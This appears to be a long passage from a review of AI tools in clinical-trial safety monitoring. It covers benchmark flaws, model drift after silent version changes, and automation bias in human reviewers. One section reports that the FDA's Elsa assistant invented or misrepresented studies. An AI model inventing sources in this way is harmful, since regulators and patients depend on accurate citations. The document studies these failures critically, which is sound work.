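The large gains are relative to a model that had no information about the patient. The right-hand column also comes from a version that received the category of each question in advance, which scored 68.5% on all 400 questions. The software scored 60.2% when it had to work out the category from the question's wording, as it would in practice. The model scored 59.2% when given all the notes with no labels, so the practical gain over that simple approach was one percentage point. Ordinary retrieval scored 51–52%.

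Adding labels without changing how the system selected facts did not improve the overall score, which went from 50.0% to 46.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Scores on negation questions rose by 22.7 points, but scores on questions about the order of events fell by 45 points. A developer who adds a "family history" label therefore also has to make the search use it.

Software scored each answer by looking for expected keywords, and it agreed with a physician's judgement only 54% of the time. On family-history questions, it didn't check whether the answer affirmed or denied the condition. An answer that wrongly attributed the brother's colitis to the participant might have passed because it contained the word "colitis".

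The answer key had similar faults. A physician audited 120 questions and found that 56% of the reference answers were defective. This was mostly because software had treated phrases such as "history of heart failure" as meaning that the condition was over, when clinicians meant that it was chronic. Eight reference answers in the benchmark assigned a relative's disease to the patient, so a system that correctly attributed the disease to the relative would have been marked wrong.

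Physicians also rated a sample of answers without knowing which system had produced them. Two outside physicians agreed in accepting 12 of 50 answers from the model with no records and 23 of 50 from the labelling system. Most of that difference came from the senior physician, who accepted 12 and 27 individually, while the other, a resident, accepted 32 and 33. Stinard discloses designing both the test and the system and founding a company that may use the technology. ClinicalBench is good evidence that negation, time and family history remain difficult, but much weaker evidence that this system solves the problem. It also doesn't score citations, so a correct answer could still have cited the wrong source.

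### Elsa and the studies that didn't exist

The best-known complaints about invented sources in drug regulation concern Elsa, the FDA's internal assistant. In June 2025, shortly after the launch, RAPS (2025), the professional society for regulatory affairs, reported that agency officials said they had taken critical steps to ensure Elsa would not hallucinate. A month later, CNN reported that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones, according to three FDA employees (Engadget, *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*, 2025). NBC Palm Springs' *Your Health Today* (2025) adds that Elsa could not access many of the documents reviewers needed. That may partly explain the invented studies.

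Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, told CNN that he had not heard those specific concerns and that staff were free not to use the tool. A government spokesperson told Engadget that CNN had taken the agency's information out of context and that some of its sources had never used the current version. When Gizmodo asked exactly what CNN had got wrong, an FDA spokesman did not answer the question. The employees' accounts are credible evidence that such errors happened, but they don't show how often.

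The press coverage of Elsa also appears to contain an attribution error. Gizmodo reports that Makary acknowledged to CNN that Elsa could "potentially hallucinate", but The Decoder, also citing CNN, attributes the remark to Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's head of AI. Walsh is probably the speaker, since The Decoder quotes the remark more fully. A reader who checked only whether someone at the FDA had made the remark would find no problem in either article.

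The 2025 complaints about Elsa are weak evidence of how the current version performs, because the system has changed a good deal since then. Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, reports that the agency replaced Elsa's underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini, and released Elsa 4.0 on May 6, 2026. The agency also combined more than 40 data sources and systems into one platform, HALO, and began connecting Elsa to it so that staff no longer have to upload documents by hand.

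Better access should make Elsa less likely to lack the document it needs, but may make it more likely to use the wrong one. A reviewer who uploaded files by hand had already limited the search to the right application, whereas a search across the whole platform may also find similar documents from other drugs and sponsors. Athni warns that retrieval errors could now spread through the review process. Makary and Walsh have since left the agency. The acting commissioner calls AI a top priority, but in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, Bilodeau (2026) reports doubts about who now leads the work.

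The FDA announcement of Elsa 4.0 contains no accuracy figures, and the law firm Hogan Lovells thinks it is still unclear to what extent the tool may invent citations. The agency says human experts verify all of Elsa's inputs, analytic processes and outputs. They can open a cited study and compare it with Elsa's answer, but verifying the analytic process would be much harder if that includes establishing which documents the model actually used.

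## Silent drift: performance that changes without an alarm

The change of model inside Elsa was public, but a system that flags trial records can also get worse after an unannounced change, and sometimes with no change to the system at all. The software keeps running, and each flag looks much like the ones before it.

Researchers saw this drift in hospital prediction models before language models were in common use. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews several examples. Models that predicted deaths in Maryland hospitals stayed useful for more than a year after training, though their performance gradually declined. Models of acute kidney injury kept ranking patients correctly for nine years, but their risk percentages became less accurate. A language model that processes free text depends on more parts than these models do, and any of them can change.

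### Changes in the records, in their meaning and in the system

Input change means the system starts to receive different records, but the right answer for any given record stays the same. Suppose a hospital adopts a note template that puts laboratory results in a linked table. Participant 1042's week-9 note might then read "labs reviewed, see table", and a system that receives only the note's text would have no ALT result to flag.

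Sometimes the meaning of a record changes while the record stays the same. Suppose a protocol amendment tells investigators to grade liver enzymes against each participant's starting value instead of the laboratory's upper limit, which is 40 for ALT. For someone who joined the trial with an ALT of 100, a result of 190 used to be grade 2 because it is nearly five times the limit. Under the new rule it might be only grade 1, because it is less than twice the starting value. A system that still assigns grade 2 is now wrong, although neither it nor the laboratory report has changed.

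After a system change, the same record produces a different output even though the right answer has not changed. For example, the system might stop flagging participant 1042's ALT after an update. *RADE* (2026) lists models, search indexes, tools and policies among the parts that change after a system goes into use. A trial system also has a prompt, and often a threshold, that somebody can edit.

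Guan and colleagues write X for the input and Y for the right answer. An input change alters P(X), the mix of records, and a changed meaning alters P(Y | X), the right answer for a given record. A system change alters only the function that turns X into an output. They call a change in how common the event is "label shift". If an amendment added a second checkpoint inhibitor and hepatitis became twice as common, precision would rise even though the system was no better at recognising hepatitis.

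### Who makes the change, and who hears of it

| Change | Kind | Who decides | Does the sponsor hear of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New countries, sites or kinds of participant | Input | Sponsor | Yes |
| New note template or laboratory method | Input | Hospital or laboratory | Often not |
| Protocol amendment | Input, meaning or both | Sponsor | Yes |
| New coding dictionary or grading criteria | Meaning | The publisher issues them; the sponsor usually chooses when to adopt them | Yes |
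| Supplier's model update | System | Model supplier | Sometimes |
| Edited prompt, threshold or document store | System | Sponsor or software vendor | Not always, if the vendor made the edit |

Even when the sponsor knows about a change, it may not occur to anyone that it could affect the AI, because the people who write protocol amendments may never speak to the people who run the flagging system.

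Changes made by hospitals are the hardest to track, because a hospital has no reason to tell a drug company that it has redesigned a form. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, also lists new analysers, reference intervals and report formats as local changes, and advises keeping these apart from supplier updates because the two may need different responses. In a trial with 50 sites, if each site altered one template a year, the system would receive a new format about once a week.

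Even after the sponsor gives a model new grading criteria, the model may cite the right amendment but still grade by the old rule. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) found a gap of 32.3 percentage points between how often models recognised revised guidance and how often they applied it. The gap was smaller in the most advanced models than in most open ones, and explicitly telling models to prioritise the new guidance reduced outdated answers.

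AI can also change how data is coded. *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) separates the effects of a new terminology version from coding changes that AI has influenced. For example, if site staff routinely accept a system's suggested terms, their records will come to resemble its outputs, and the two will agree more often whether or not the terms are right.

### Twenty more missed events

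Suppose a system processes 10,000 notes a month, and 100 of them record an event. Its sensitivity is 90%, and it wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 notes. Then its sensitivity falls to 70%:

| | Events found | Events missed | False flags | Total flags |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before | 90 | 10 | 495 | 585 |
| After | 70 | 30 | 495 | 565 |

The system now misses three times as many events, but the total number of flags has fallen by only 20, or 3.4%. Even if every month had exactly 10,000 notes and 100 events, chance alone would give the monthly total a standard deviation of about 22 flags. Real months vary more. A public holiday that reduced the number of notes by 340 would also lower the total by 20.

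Somebody who averaged the monthly totals would need about five months of data before the drop reached twice its standard error. By then the system would have missed 100 extra events. If the false-positive rate also rose from 5.0% to 5.2%, the total would return to 585 and averaging would never detect the extra missed events.

Reviewers who check every flag have a better clue, because they see confirmed events fall from 90 to 70. However, confirmed events would also fall if the drug had started to cause less harm, so a sponsor might easily mistake the drop for good news.

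Losses at one site are even harder to see. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) warns that monitoring pooled outputs overlooks what happens at single sites. If the 100 events came equally from 20 sites and the system began to miss every event at one of them, overall sensitivity would fall only from 90% to 85.5%.

Some failures are much easier to notice. In small exploratory tests, *IatroBench* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned no text for about one in six clinical prompts, nearly always after using up their output length limit. If flagging software counted an empty output as "no flag", this failure rate would cut sensitivity from 90% to 75%. But false flags would fall in the same proportion, leaving about 490 flags instead of 585, and somebody would probably ask why.

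Drift can bias a trial's results as well as delay its alerts. In a randomised trial, both groups usually run at the same time, so a fall in sensitivity affects them about equally. In a dose-escalation trial, later participants get higher doses. Suppose 10% of participants have an event on the low dose and 12% on the high dose, and sensitivity falls from 90% to 70% between the two. Even if reviewers remove every false flag, the recorded rates will be 9% and 8.4%, and the higher dose will look slightly safer. Any database that accumulates records while its model changes has this weakness. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (2026) warns that different models may classify the same document differently even under the same extraction rules.

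### A fall from 0.92 to 0.76

Measurements from live clinical systems are scarce. According to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), most radiology AI in use lacks robust performance monitoring. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) notes that hospitals seldom share real, labelled examples of drift.

Gallifant and colleagues' system had an F1 of 0.92 for detecting current immune-related events in 263 old notes from patients treated between 2015 and 2024. From May to July 2025, they ran it on 884 new notes in a silent deployment, where it processed live data but clinicians did not see its outputs. On these notes, its F1 was 0.72 for current events, 0.79 for past events and 0.76 overall.

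Gallifant and colleagues attribute the fall to drift in documentation and in the mix of cases, pointing out that the notes were years newer and came from different record templates. They may be right, but the comparison can't show that drift caused the fall.

The scores from the two phases aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. The 0.92 covers only whether the note records a current event for each condition. The live scores pool three kinds of label (the event's grade, whether the clinician blamed the drug, and how certain the clinician was) for six conditions and two time frames, which makes 36 labels per note and 31,824 altogether. Comparing one kind of label at a time is fairer. For whether the clinician blamed the drug, F1 was 0.92 to 0.94 on the old notes and 0.77 on the live ones. For certainty, it was 0.93 to 0.94 on the old notes and 0.80 on the live ones.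 So the system probably did do worse on the live notes, and the change of labels doesn't explain the whole gap.

Other explanations are possible. The team had compared many combinations of models and designs on the same 263 notes and kept the best, so its score was probably due partly to luck. The live notes also covered a broader range of cases and writing styles. A research assistant working alone labelled 782 of the 884 live notes, although the assistant had agreed closely with an oncologist on the first 102.

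Events may also have been rarer in the live notes, which lowers F1 even if the system is just as accurate. (The retrospective score averages in how well the system recognised event-free notes, which softens this effect.)

A lower score on a newer dataset doesn't show that performance declined over time. If the system already scored 0.76 in the first week of May, it was never as good on the newer notes as its score on the old ones suggested, and it didn't deteriorate in use. Separate scores for May, June and July, on the same labels, would help distinguish these possibilities, but the published results combine the three months. In a separate field study, two research coordinators worked with the system for three months, and their grades agreed with the system's about equally well throughout. But they could see its suggestions, which may have influenced their grades.

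The result is therefore good evidence that a retrospective test can overstate how well a system will perform in practice, but weak evidence of drift.

### The same telephone calls on three dates

A better way to look for a system change is to run the same records through the system again. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, did this with data from a Chinese heart-imaging trial. Staff had telephoned participants after a year to ask what had happened to them. From the transcripts, GPT-4 had to determine whether the participant was the one speaking, had died, had gone into hospital, had had surgery and was taking medication. Follow-up professionals listened to the recordings to set the reference standard. The team ran GPT-4 on 321 recordings from one hospital at three dates:

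| Date | Overall agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| September 2023 | 87.5% | 96.1% | 90.8% |
| January 2024 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 80.8% |
| April 2025 | 87.3% | 91.7% | 97.5% |

Between September 2023 and April 2025, the share of "yes" answers that GPT-4 missed more than doubled, from 3.9% to 8.3%, while its false-positive rate fell from 9.2% to 2.5%. Overall agreement was about the same on both dates, so it would not have revealed either change. In between, in January 2024, the false-positive rate was 19.2%. If the sponsor had set up its review process in September 2023, reviewers would have faced about twice the rate of false alarms four months later.

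These figures come from real trial data, but they don't measure how many serious events GPT-4 would have missed. In the recordings from the three hospitals, more than three-quarters of the "yes" answers were about who was speaking or whether the participant took medication. Only 22 participants had died. The GPT-4 versions tested are also long out of date. Shi and colleagues built a competing model, Fu-LLM, and present it as more robust over time, but they compare one set of Fu-LLM scores with three from GPT-4. That comparison shows that Fu-LLM was more accurate overall, but not that it was more stable.

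### Better on average, worse on some cases

Model updates often improve accuracy. In *Evaluating large language models for automated TNM staging from PET-CT reports*, accuracy at identifying a cancer's stage from scan reports rose from 0.60 with ChatGPT 3.5 to 0.74 with ChatGPT 4o and 0.82 with ChatGPT 5. *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, a small pilot on research protocols and consent forms, found that GPT-4 extracted a study's objectives and background correctly in 30% of runs and GPT-4o in 80%.

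An update can improve some answers and make others worse. *Comparing clinical decision-making between colposcopists and large language models* tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 on managing abnormal cervical findings. The newer model did better on precancerous lesions (82% correct, up from 73%) and worse on cancers (43%, down from 71%). The percentages fit a set of 23 cases with seven cancers, which would mean the newer model got three cancers right instead of five. That is too few cases to show which model is better. A test set for a rare event in a trial might be just as small, leaving the sponsor with the same uncertainty.

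*Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* tested three chatbots on 12 clinical scenarios in April 2024 and again in March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven scenarios, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some of the new answers followed the guidelines more closely and others less. Chatbots can also answer the same question differently on the same day, so updates may not account for every change.

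Larger tests outside medicine give firmer evidence. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, kept the prompts fixed and had successive versions of several models grade how relevant passages were to search queries, a task that resembles the retrieval step in a trial system. Between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, exact agreement with human graders on one dataset fell from 56% to 36% with one prompt but rose from 39% to 45% with another. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better overall than version 3.1 but misgraded 5.7% of the passages that 3.1 had graded correctly. Three runs of some of the Gemini models gave almost identical overall scores, so chance explains little of the difference between versions.

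*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found similar swings in essay scoring. Agreement improved when Claude Sonnet went from version 4 to 4.5 and worsened from 4.5 to 4.6. The team had predicted "silent drift", in which a new version would mark more or less severely while agreement stayed the same. Instead, agreement clearly changed in four of the five updates studied. The paper calls such updates "loud", but users would notice the change only if they scored the same essays with both versions.

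Prompts that leave a requirement unstated are especially vulnerable to model updates. In *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), most updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3 changed little or helped, but performance got worse in 22.9% of cases. Large losses were nearly twice as common when the prompt did not mention the requirement. One minor GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to produce text that a reader could skim. A prompt for safety summaries might not ask for abnormal laboratory values that lack a diagnosis, because the old model included them anyway. After an update, participant 1042's ALT of 190 could disappear from the summary even though nobody had edited the prompt.

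### A new model under an old name

Suppliers often let customers request a model by a general name that points to the current version. OpenAI pointed the name "chat-latest" at a new version on June 24, 2026, according to its *Changelog*. Software that used the name would have kept running without an error message. Microsoft offers automatic upgrades for the OpenAI models it sells through Azure. Daniel, a customer, posted settings on Microsoft's support forum that included the upgrade policy "Once a new default version is available".

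Research is also harder to interpret when different versions of a model share a name. *Same Name, Moving Target* (Zhang, 2026) points out that papers on mental health care used "GPT-4" for several versions that behaved differently. In a much-cited example, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between the March and June 2023 versions. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* found different medical scores for the July and October 2024 releases of Claude 3.5.

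A sponsor can avoid this by requesting a version with a fixed date. Even a dated version may not always behave the same way, because the supplier could still change the software that runs it. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment with a dated version of GPT-4o that found a strong effect in May 2026 and exactly none in all eight runs in June. The paper concludes that OpenAI must have updated the model silently, but a fault in the experiment's own software could also produce eight zeros. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) suggests a hidden change because code from one Claude model passed its tests one day and failed the next, but ordinary randomness could explain that.

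Dated versions also expire. Gallifant and colleagues ran their live test on GPT-4.1 mini and published the results on October 29, 2026. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced that it would shut that model down on January 14, 2027, and recommended gpt-6-luna as the replacement. A hospital that adopted the system on the day of publication would have had 11 weeks to test a different model. OpenAI says it gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less, but it gave GPT-4.1 mini's users three. On Azure, the model may already have been retired by the time the results were published, since a June 2026 version of Microsoft's schedule listed its retirement date as October 14, 2026. Microsoft also reserves the right to retire a model at shorter notice if it finds a security or compliance problem.

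A trial that runs for several years may therefore outlast more than one model. The sponsor will receive a notice of each replacement, but won't learn from the notice which adverse events the new model will miss.

Running an open model on the sponsor's own servers removes the supplier's deadline. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* recommends freezing the version and testing again before any upgrade. Newer models in that study generally scored higher, but their scores varied too much for release date to be a reliable guide to performance. A frozen model's medical knowledge gradually goes out of date, and freezing doesn't protect against changes in the input. If a hospital moved participant 1042's ALT into a linked table, both a frozen model and a new one would miss it.

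## How well human reviewers catch the errors

The usual answer to all five failures is to have a person check the output. SCOPE Summit's *Guarding Against “AI Slop” in Clinical Research* (2026), an article from a clinical-trials conference, includes required human checkpoints for high-risk outputs among its safeguards. A checkpoint makes a system safe only if four premises hold:

1. The reviewer sees the error, or at least the record where it happened.
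2. The reviewer has the evidence to recognise it, and time to use that evidence.
3. The reviewer judges independently instead of adopting the system's answer.
4. The correction comes early enough, and carries enough authority, to change the outcome.

### Where each premise fails

| Failure | Does the output reveal it? | What the reviewer has to check | Does a correction repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
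| False positive | Yes, there is a flag to question | The flagged record | Yes |
| False negative | No | Records without flags | Yes, if it comes before the harm grows |
| Hallucinated finding | The statement is visible but looks like any other | The whole file | Only if nobody has acted on it or copied it |
| Source-attribution error | The link is visible but looks like any other | The linked document, its date and its participant number | Only if nobody has acted on it or copied it |
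| Silent drift | No | Earlier outputs on the same records | For one record, but the system keeps making the error |

Review works best against false positives. In the earlier example of 1,000 participants, a perfect reviewer who saw only the 135 flags would raise precision from 30% to 100% but leave sensitivity at 80%, because the ten missed events had no flag. A reviewer who wrongly dismissed a few flags would lower sensitivity.

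The fourth premise, that reviewers can undo the errors they catch, gets the least attention. Suppose participant 1042's summary wrongly says "biopsy-confirmed hepatitis". The investigator reads it on Monday and stops the drug. When a medical monitor deletes the phrase on Friday, the participant is still off treatment. A monitor who notices that the system has stopped flagging raised ALT can add the missing flag by hand, but probably can't restore the previous version of the model. A legal duty to oversee the system would not put the participant back on treatment or enable the monitor to restore the model.

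Omissions are hard to catch even for a reviewer who has both the summary and the record because, as Lin and colleagues point out, there is no fixed set of claims to verify. People may still be better at catching them than the automated checkers described earlier. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

Software can help reviewers by flagging possible omissions in a summary, although the best direct test is very small. *CARE* (2026) describes a tool that flags likely omissions and hallucinations in medical summaries. Three clinicians reviewed some documents with the flags and some without, and highlighted about the same number of items either way (33.6 and 33.2 per review). The study counted an omission as found if the clinician highlighted it or the tool flagged it, even if the clinician ignored the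 flag. The flags alone covered 56.7% of the omissions.

### Clinicians who receive wrong answers

The third premise is the most tested. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard the evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the aid did not flag. Accepting the false pneumonitis flag on participant 1042 is an error of commission, while missing the ALT of 190 because the system did not flag it is an error of omission.

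*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, but still substantially, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

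More recent experiments have used language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six fictional cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. Half could consult GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. The other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and this group scored 14 percentage points lower after adjustment.

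That average covers all six cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the three error-free ones, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Physicians also chose whether to look at the recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who looked may have been larger. But the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group working unaided, so its results can't separate the harm done by bad advice from the loss of useful help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have an unaided baseline, and incorrect AI support reduced accuracy below it.

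Checking an AI-drafted message resembles a medical monitor's review of an AI summary. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The physicians could edit the replies before sending them. epocrates reports that 35–45% of the erroneous drafts were sent unedited, and that 75% of the participants considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

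Some results look much milder. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw AI advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. The 560 include assessments where the advice was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate among experts who were right and then saw wrong advice is higher. Time pressure did not change the 7% figure, but it made the resulting estimates worse.

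In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, see an answer from the open model Llama 4 Scout with its sources, and answer again. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians went from right to wrong in 23 of 736 decisions, or 3%. But in the 48 decisions where the physician began right and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer 17 times, or 35%. For a sponsor that is counting on reviewers to stop errors, 35% is the relevant figure, because the 3% also counts decisions where the model was right.

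*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary practice in which a classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment from the notes of those who did not. This suggests that physicians did not routinely defer to the chatbot or copy its assessment wholesale, but such a test would miss a handful of accepted errors because they would change the notes too little.

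A more accurate system may make the remaining errors harder to catch. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) warns of this, and SCOPE Summit describes how it might happen in a trial, with the team gradually reviewing a tool's output less closely after it performs well. An unnoticed decline in the system's accuracy (silent drift) would then be especially dangerous, because reviewers would have just learned to trust it.

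### Seventeen trial staff and twenty notes

Most of these experiments tested physicians making diagnoses. Gallifant and colleagues tested 16 clinical research coordinators and a research nurse on a task much closer to trial oversight. Each person labelled 20 oncology notes for six immune-related events, ten with the AI system and ten by hand. The team randomised the order and the set of notes. For the ten AI-assisted notes, the system had already filled in the labels and highlighted the supporting phrases.

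| Measure | By hand | With the system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Median time per note | 428 seconds | 242 seconds |
| Notes with all six current grades right | 19.4% | 25.9% |
| Individual current grades right | 76.3% | 80.9% |
| Agreement on current grades, note set A | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Agreement on current grades, note set B | 0.51 | 0.82 |

(Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

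The AI-assisted workflow saved a lot of time, though some of the saving may come from the software around the model. Staff working by hand used a spreadsheet, which they rated 45.7 out of 100 for usability, compared with 67.4 for the AI-assisted workflow.

The gain in accuracy is smaller and less certain. Few notes had all six grades right, because if each grade has a 76.3% chance of being right, all six will be right only 20% of the time. The share of notes with all six right rose from 19.4% to 25.9%, which is 11 more notes out of 170, and the confidence interval only just excludes no effect. The rise in the accuracy of individual grades could easily be chance. Staff clearly improved at recording whether the clinician blamed the drug, from 84% to 93%.

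Agreement rose far more than accuracy, which is a reason for caution because reviewers may be agreeing on the system's errors. Suppose the system enters grade 3 for participant 1042's ALT, which is really grade 2. Working by hand, five reviewers might enter three 2s, a 1 and a 3, and the disagreement would prompt somebody to check. With the system, all five might accept the 3, and nobody would have a reason to check.

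Copying can produce this pattern even when accuracy improves. If two people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and err independently, they agree on 68% of them (0.8² + 0.2²). If both instead copy a system that is right 84% of the time, their accuracy rises by four percentage points and their agreement rises by 32, to 100%.

The team's earlier field study is similarly ambiguous. The two coordinators agreed more with the system (a kappa of 0.89) than with each other (0.80). They may have started from the system's answer and occasionally departed from it, or they may have been careful and the system accurate.

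Gallifant and colleagues think the staff probably anchored on the suggestions. They acknowledge that this could lead to complacency and that they did not design the study to separate the two effects. A follow-up could plant wrong labels, or compare agreement on notes the system got right with agreement on notes it got wrong. High agreement on the notes it got wrong would mean shared errors. The 20 notes also came from the old collection, on which the system scored better than it later did on live data, so reviewers may have had fewer errors to catch than they would in practice.

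### Two pairs of reviewers and 160 patients

The skin-reaction study, *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework*, shows a clearer gain in accuracy. Two pairs of trained reviewers, none of them dermatologists, judged whether patients on checkpoint inhibitors had developed a skin reaction to the drug. One pair reviewed the patients' notes by hand, while the other received a yes-or-no recommendation from GPT-4o with excerpts from the notes. A dermatologist who specialises in cancer patients set the reference standard.

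The assisted pair had fewer misses and fewer false positives, which raised the F1 score to 0.88, compared with 0.77 without the model. Sensitivity was 0.91 with the model and 0.79 without it, and specificity was 0.92 with it and 0.87 without. Agreement between the reviewers also rose, from a kappa of 0.50 to 0.82, and they were apparently agreeing on more correct answers.

Only four people took part in the study, and each pair used one method throughout, so the results would look the same if the assisted pair were simply better reviewers. Gallifant and colleagues avoided this problem by having everyone use both methods. The assisted pair also did better than GPT-4o alone, which had a sensitivity of 0.82 and a specificity of 0.88. That suggests they corrected some of its mistakes, but the model's scores come from a separate test on 100 patients' notes. The time saving comes from a survey of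 the reviewers, and the paper reports it inconsistently, as about half in one place and as a drop from 15 minutes to 10 in another.

### Choosing which patients to review

*Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to choose which records reviewers check when they can't check them all. The researchers, who work for the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, were counting lines of therapy, the successive stages of a cancer patient's treatment. They used GPT-5 mini to decide whether each change of drugs began a new line.

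Clinicians had already ruled on all 780 changes in 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, so the team could simulate reviewing the patients in different orders. It measured how many patients reviewers would have to check before residual error (unreviewed patients with at least one wrong decision, as a share of the whole group) fell to 5%:

| Who gets reviewed first | Share of patients reviewed |
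|---|---:|
| Patients whose answers are wrong (needs the answers in advance) | 29.8% |
| Lowest confidence, based on clinicians' past rulings | 44.6% |
| Lowest confidence, as stated by the model | 62.2% |
| Random order | 81.9% |

The model's confidence scores were a poor guide to its errors, because 96% of its decisions scored 8 or more out of 10. The errors were concentrated in a few situations. Changes involving a transplant made up 9% of all changes but 34% of the errors.

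The better method groups similar changes and learns from clinicians' rulings on each group. Take a patient who pauses a regimen and then restarts it. Suppose clinicians have ruled on eight such restarts and called two of them a new line. The estimated chance that a restart is a new line is (2 + 1) ÷ (8 + 2), or 30%. If the model calls the next restart a new line, the starting estimate is that it has a 70% chance of being wrong. The method then adds the model's record on that kind of call:

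chance of error = (calls overturned + 4 × starting estimate) ÷ (calls reviewed + 4)

If clinicians have reviewed four such calls and overturned three, the chance of error is (3 + 2.8) ÷ 8, or 72.5%. As clinicians review more calls, the model's record counts for more relative to the starting estimate. The system multiplies the confidence for all of a patient's changes to get a score, and sends the patients with the lowest scores to reviewers.

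In practice, reviewers would have to check more than 44.6% of the patients, because they wouldn't know when the true error had reached 5%. They would have to rely on the method's own estimate, which typically reached 5% only after they had reviewed 56%. The equivalent figure with the model's stated confidence was 84%.

The simulation also treats every clinician's ruling as correct, so it leaves out automation bias. Suppose 30 of 100 patients start with an error, and careful selection sends 25 of those 30 to reviewers. If the reviewers miss a fifth of the 25 errors, 10 errors remain in total, and the final error rate is 10%, twice the 5% target.

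This approach is appealing for safety review because it can send reviewers to records with no flag. A sponsor could learn, for example, that clinicians often overturn "no event" when a note mentions fatigue and dark urine. It would work less well when the evidence never reached the model. If participant 1042's ALT result was in a table that the system couldn't process, the note would look like hundreds of routine ones and get a high confidence score.

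### Judging before seeing the output

Asking reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the system's can help protect their independence. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. It doesn't eliminate over-reliance, since the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered first and still abandoned about a third of the correct answers that the model contradicted. The order may also matter less than it seems. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion.

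Asking reviewers for a first answer also leaves a record. A sponsor can count how often reviewers change their minds and, by later checking some of those cases, how often they were right to. Without the first answer, the sponsor can't tell from the data whether a reviewer agrees with the system or has stopped looking.

In Gallifant and colleagues' study, labelling a note by hand took about seven minutes, so a reviewer who did that before consulting the system would save no time. It seems more sensible to reserve this method for severe events and a random sample of the rest.

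### Highlighted evidence

Highlighting the supporting text requires fewer resources, and Gallifant and colleagues' participants valued it, but it can make a wrong output more persuasive. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians who were right when the model was wrong kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. Physicians who were wrong when the model was right also adopted its answer more often if they thought a source supported it (76.9% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise).

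The numbers are small, and nobody randomised how convincing the sources looked, so physicians who already found the wrong answer plausible may have been more likely to see support for it. Still, the result fits other evidence. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm done by biased AI advice. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone, but can increase it otherwise.

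A highlight on "ALT 190 U/L" with the date and participant number beside it should help, because the reviewer can confirm it in seconds. A highlighted paragraph about liver injury, offered as support for "the study drug caused hepatitis", may do more harm than good. Highlights don't help the reviewer find an event that the system missed, and may draw attention away from the line that mentions it.

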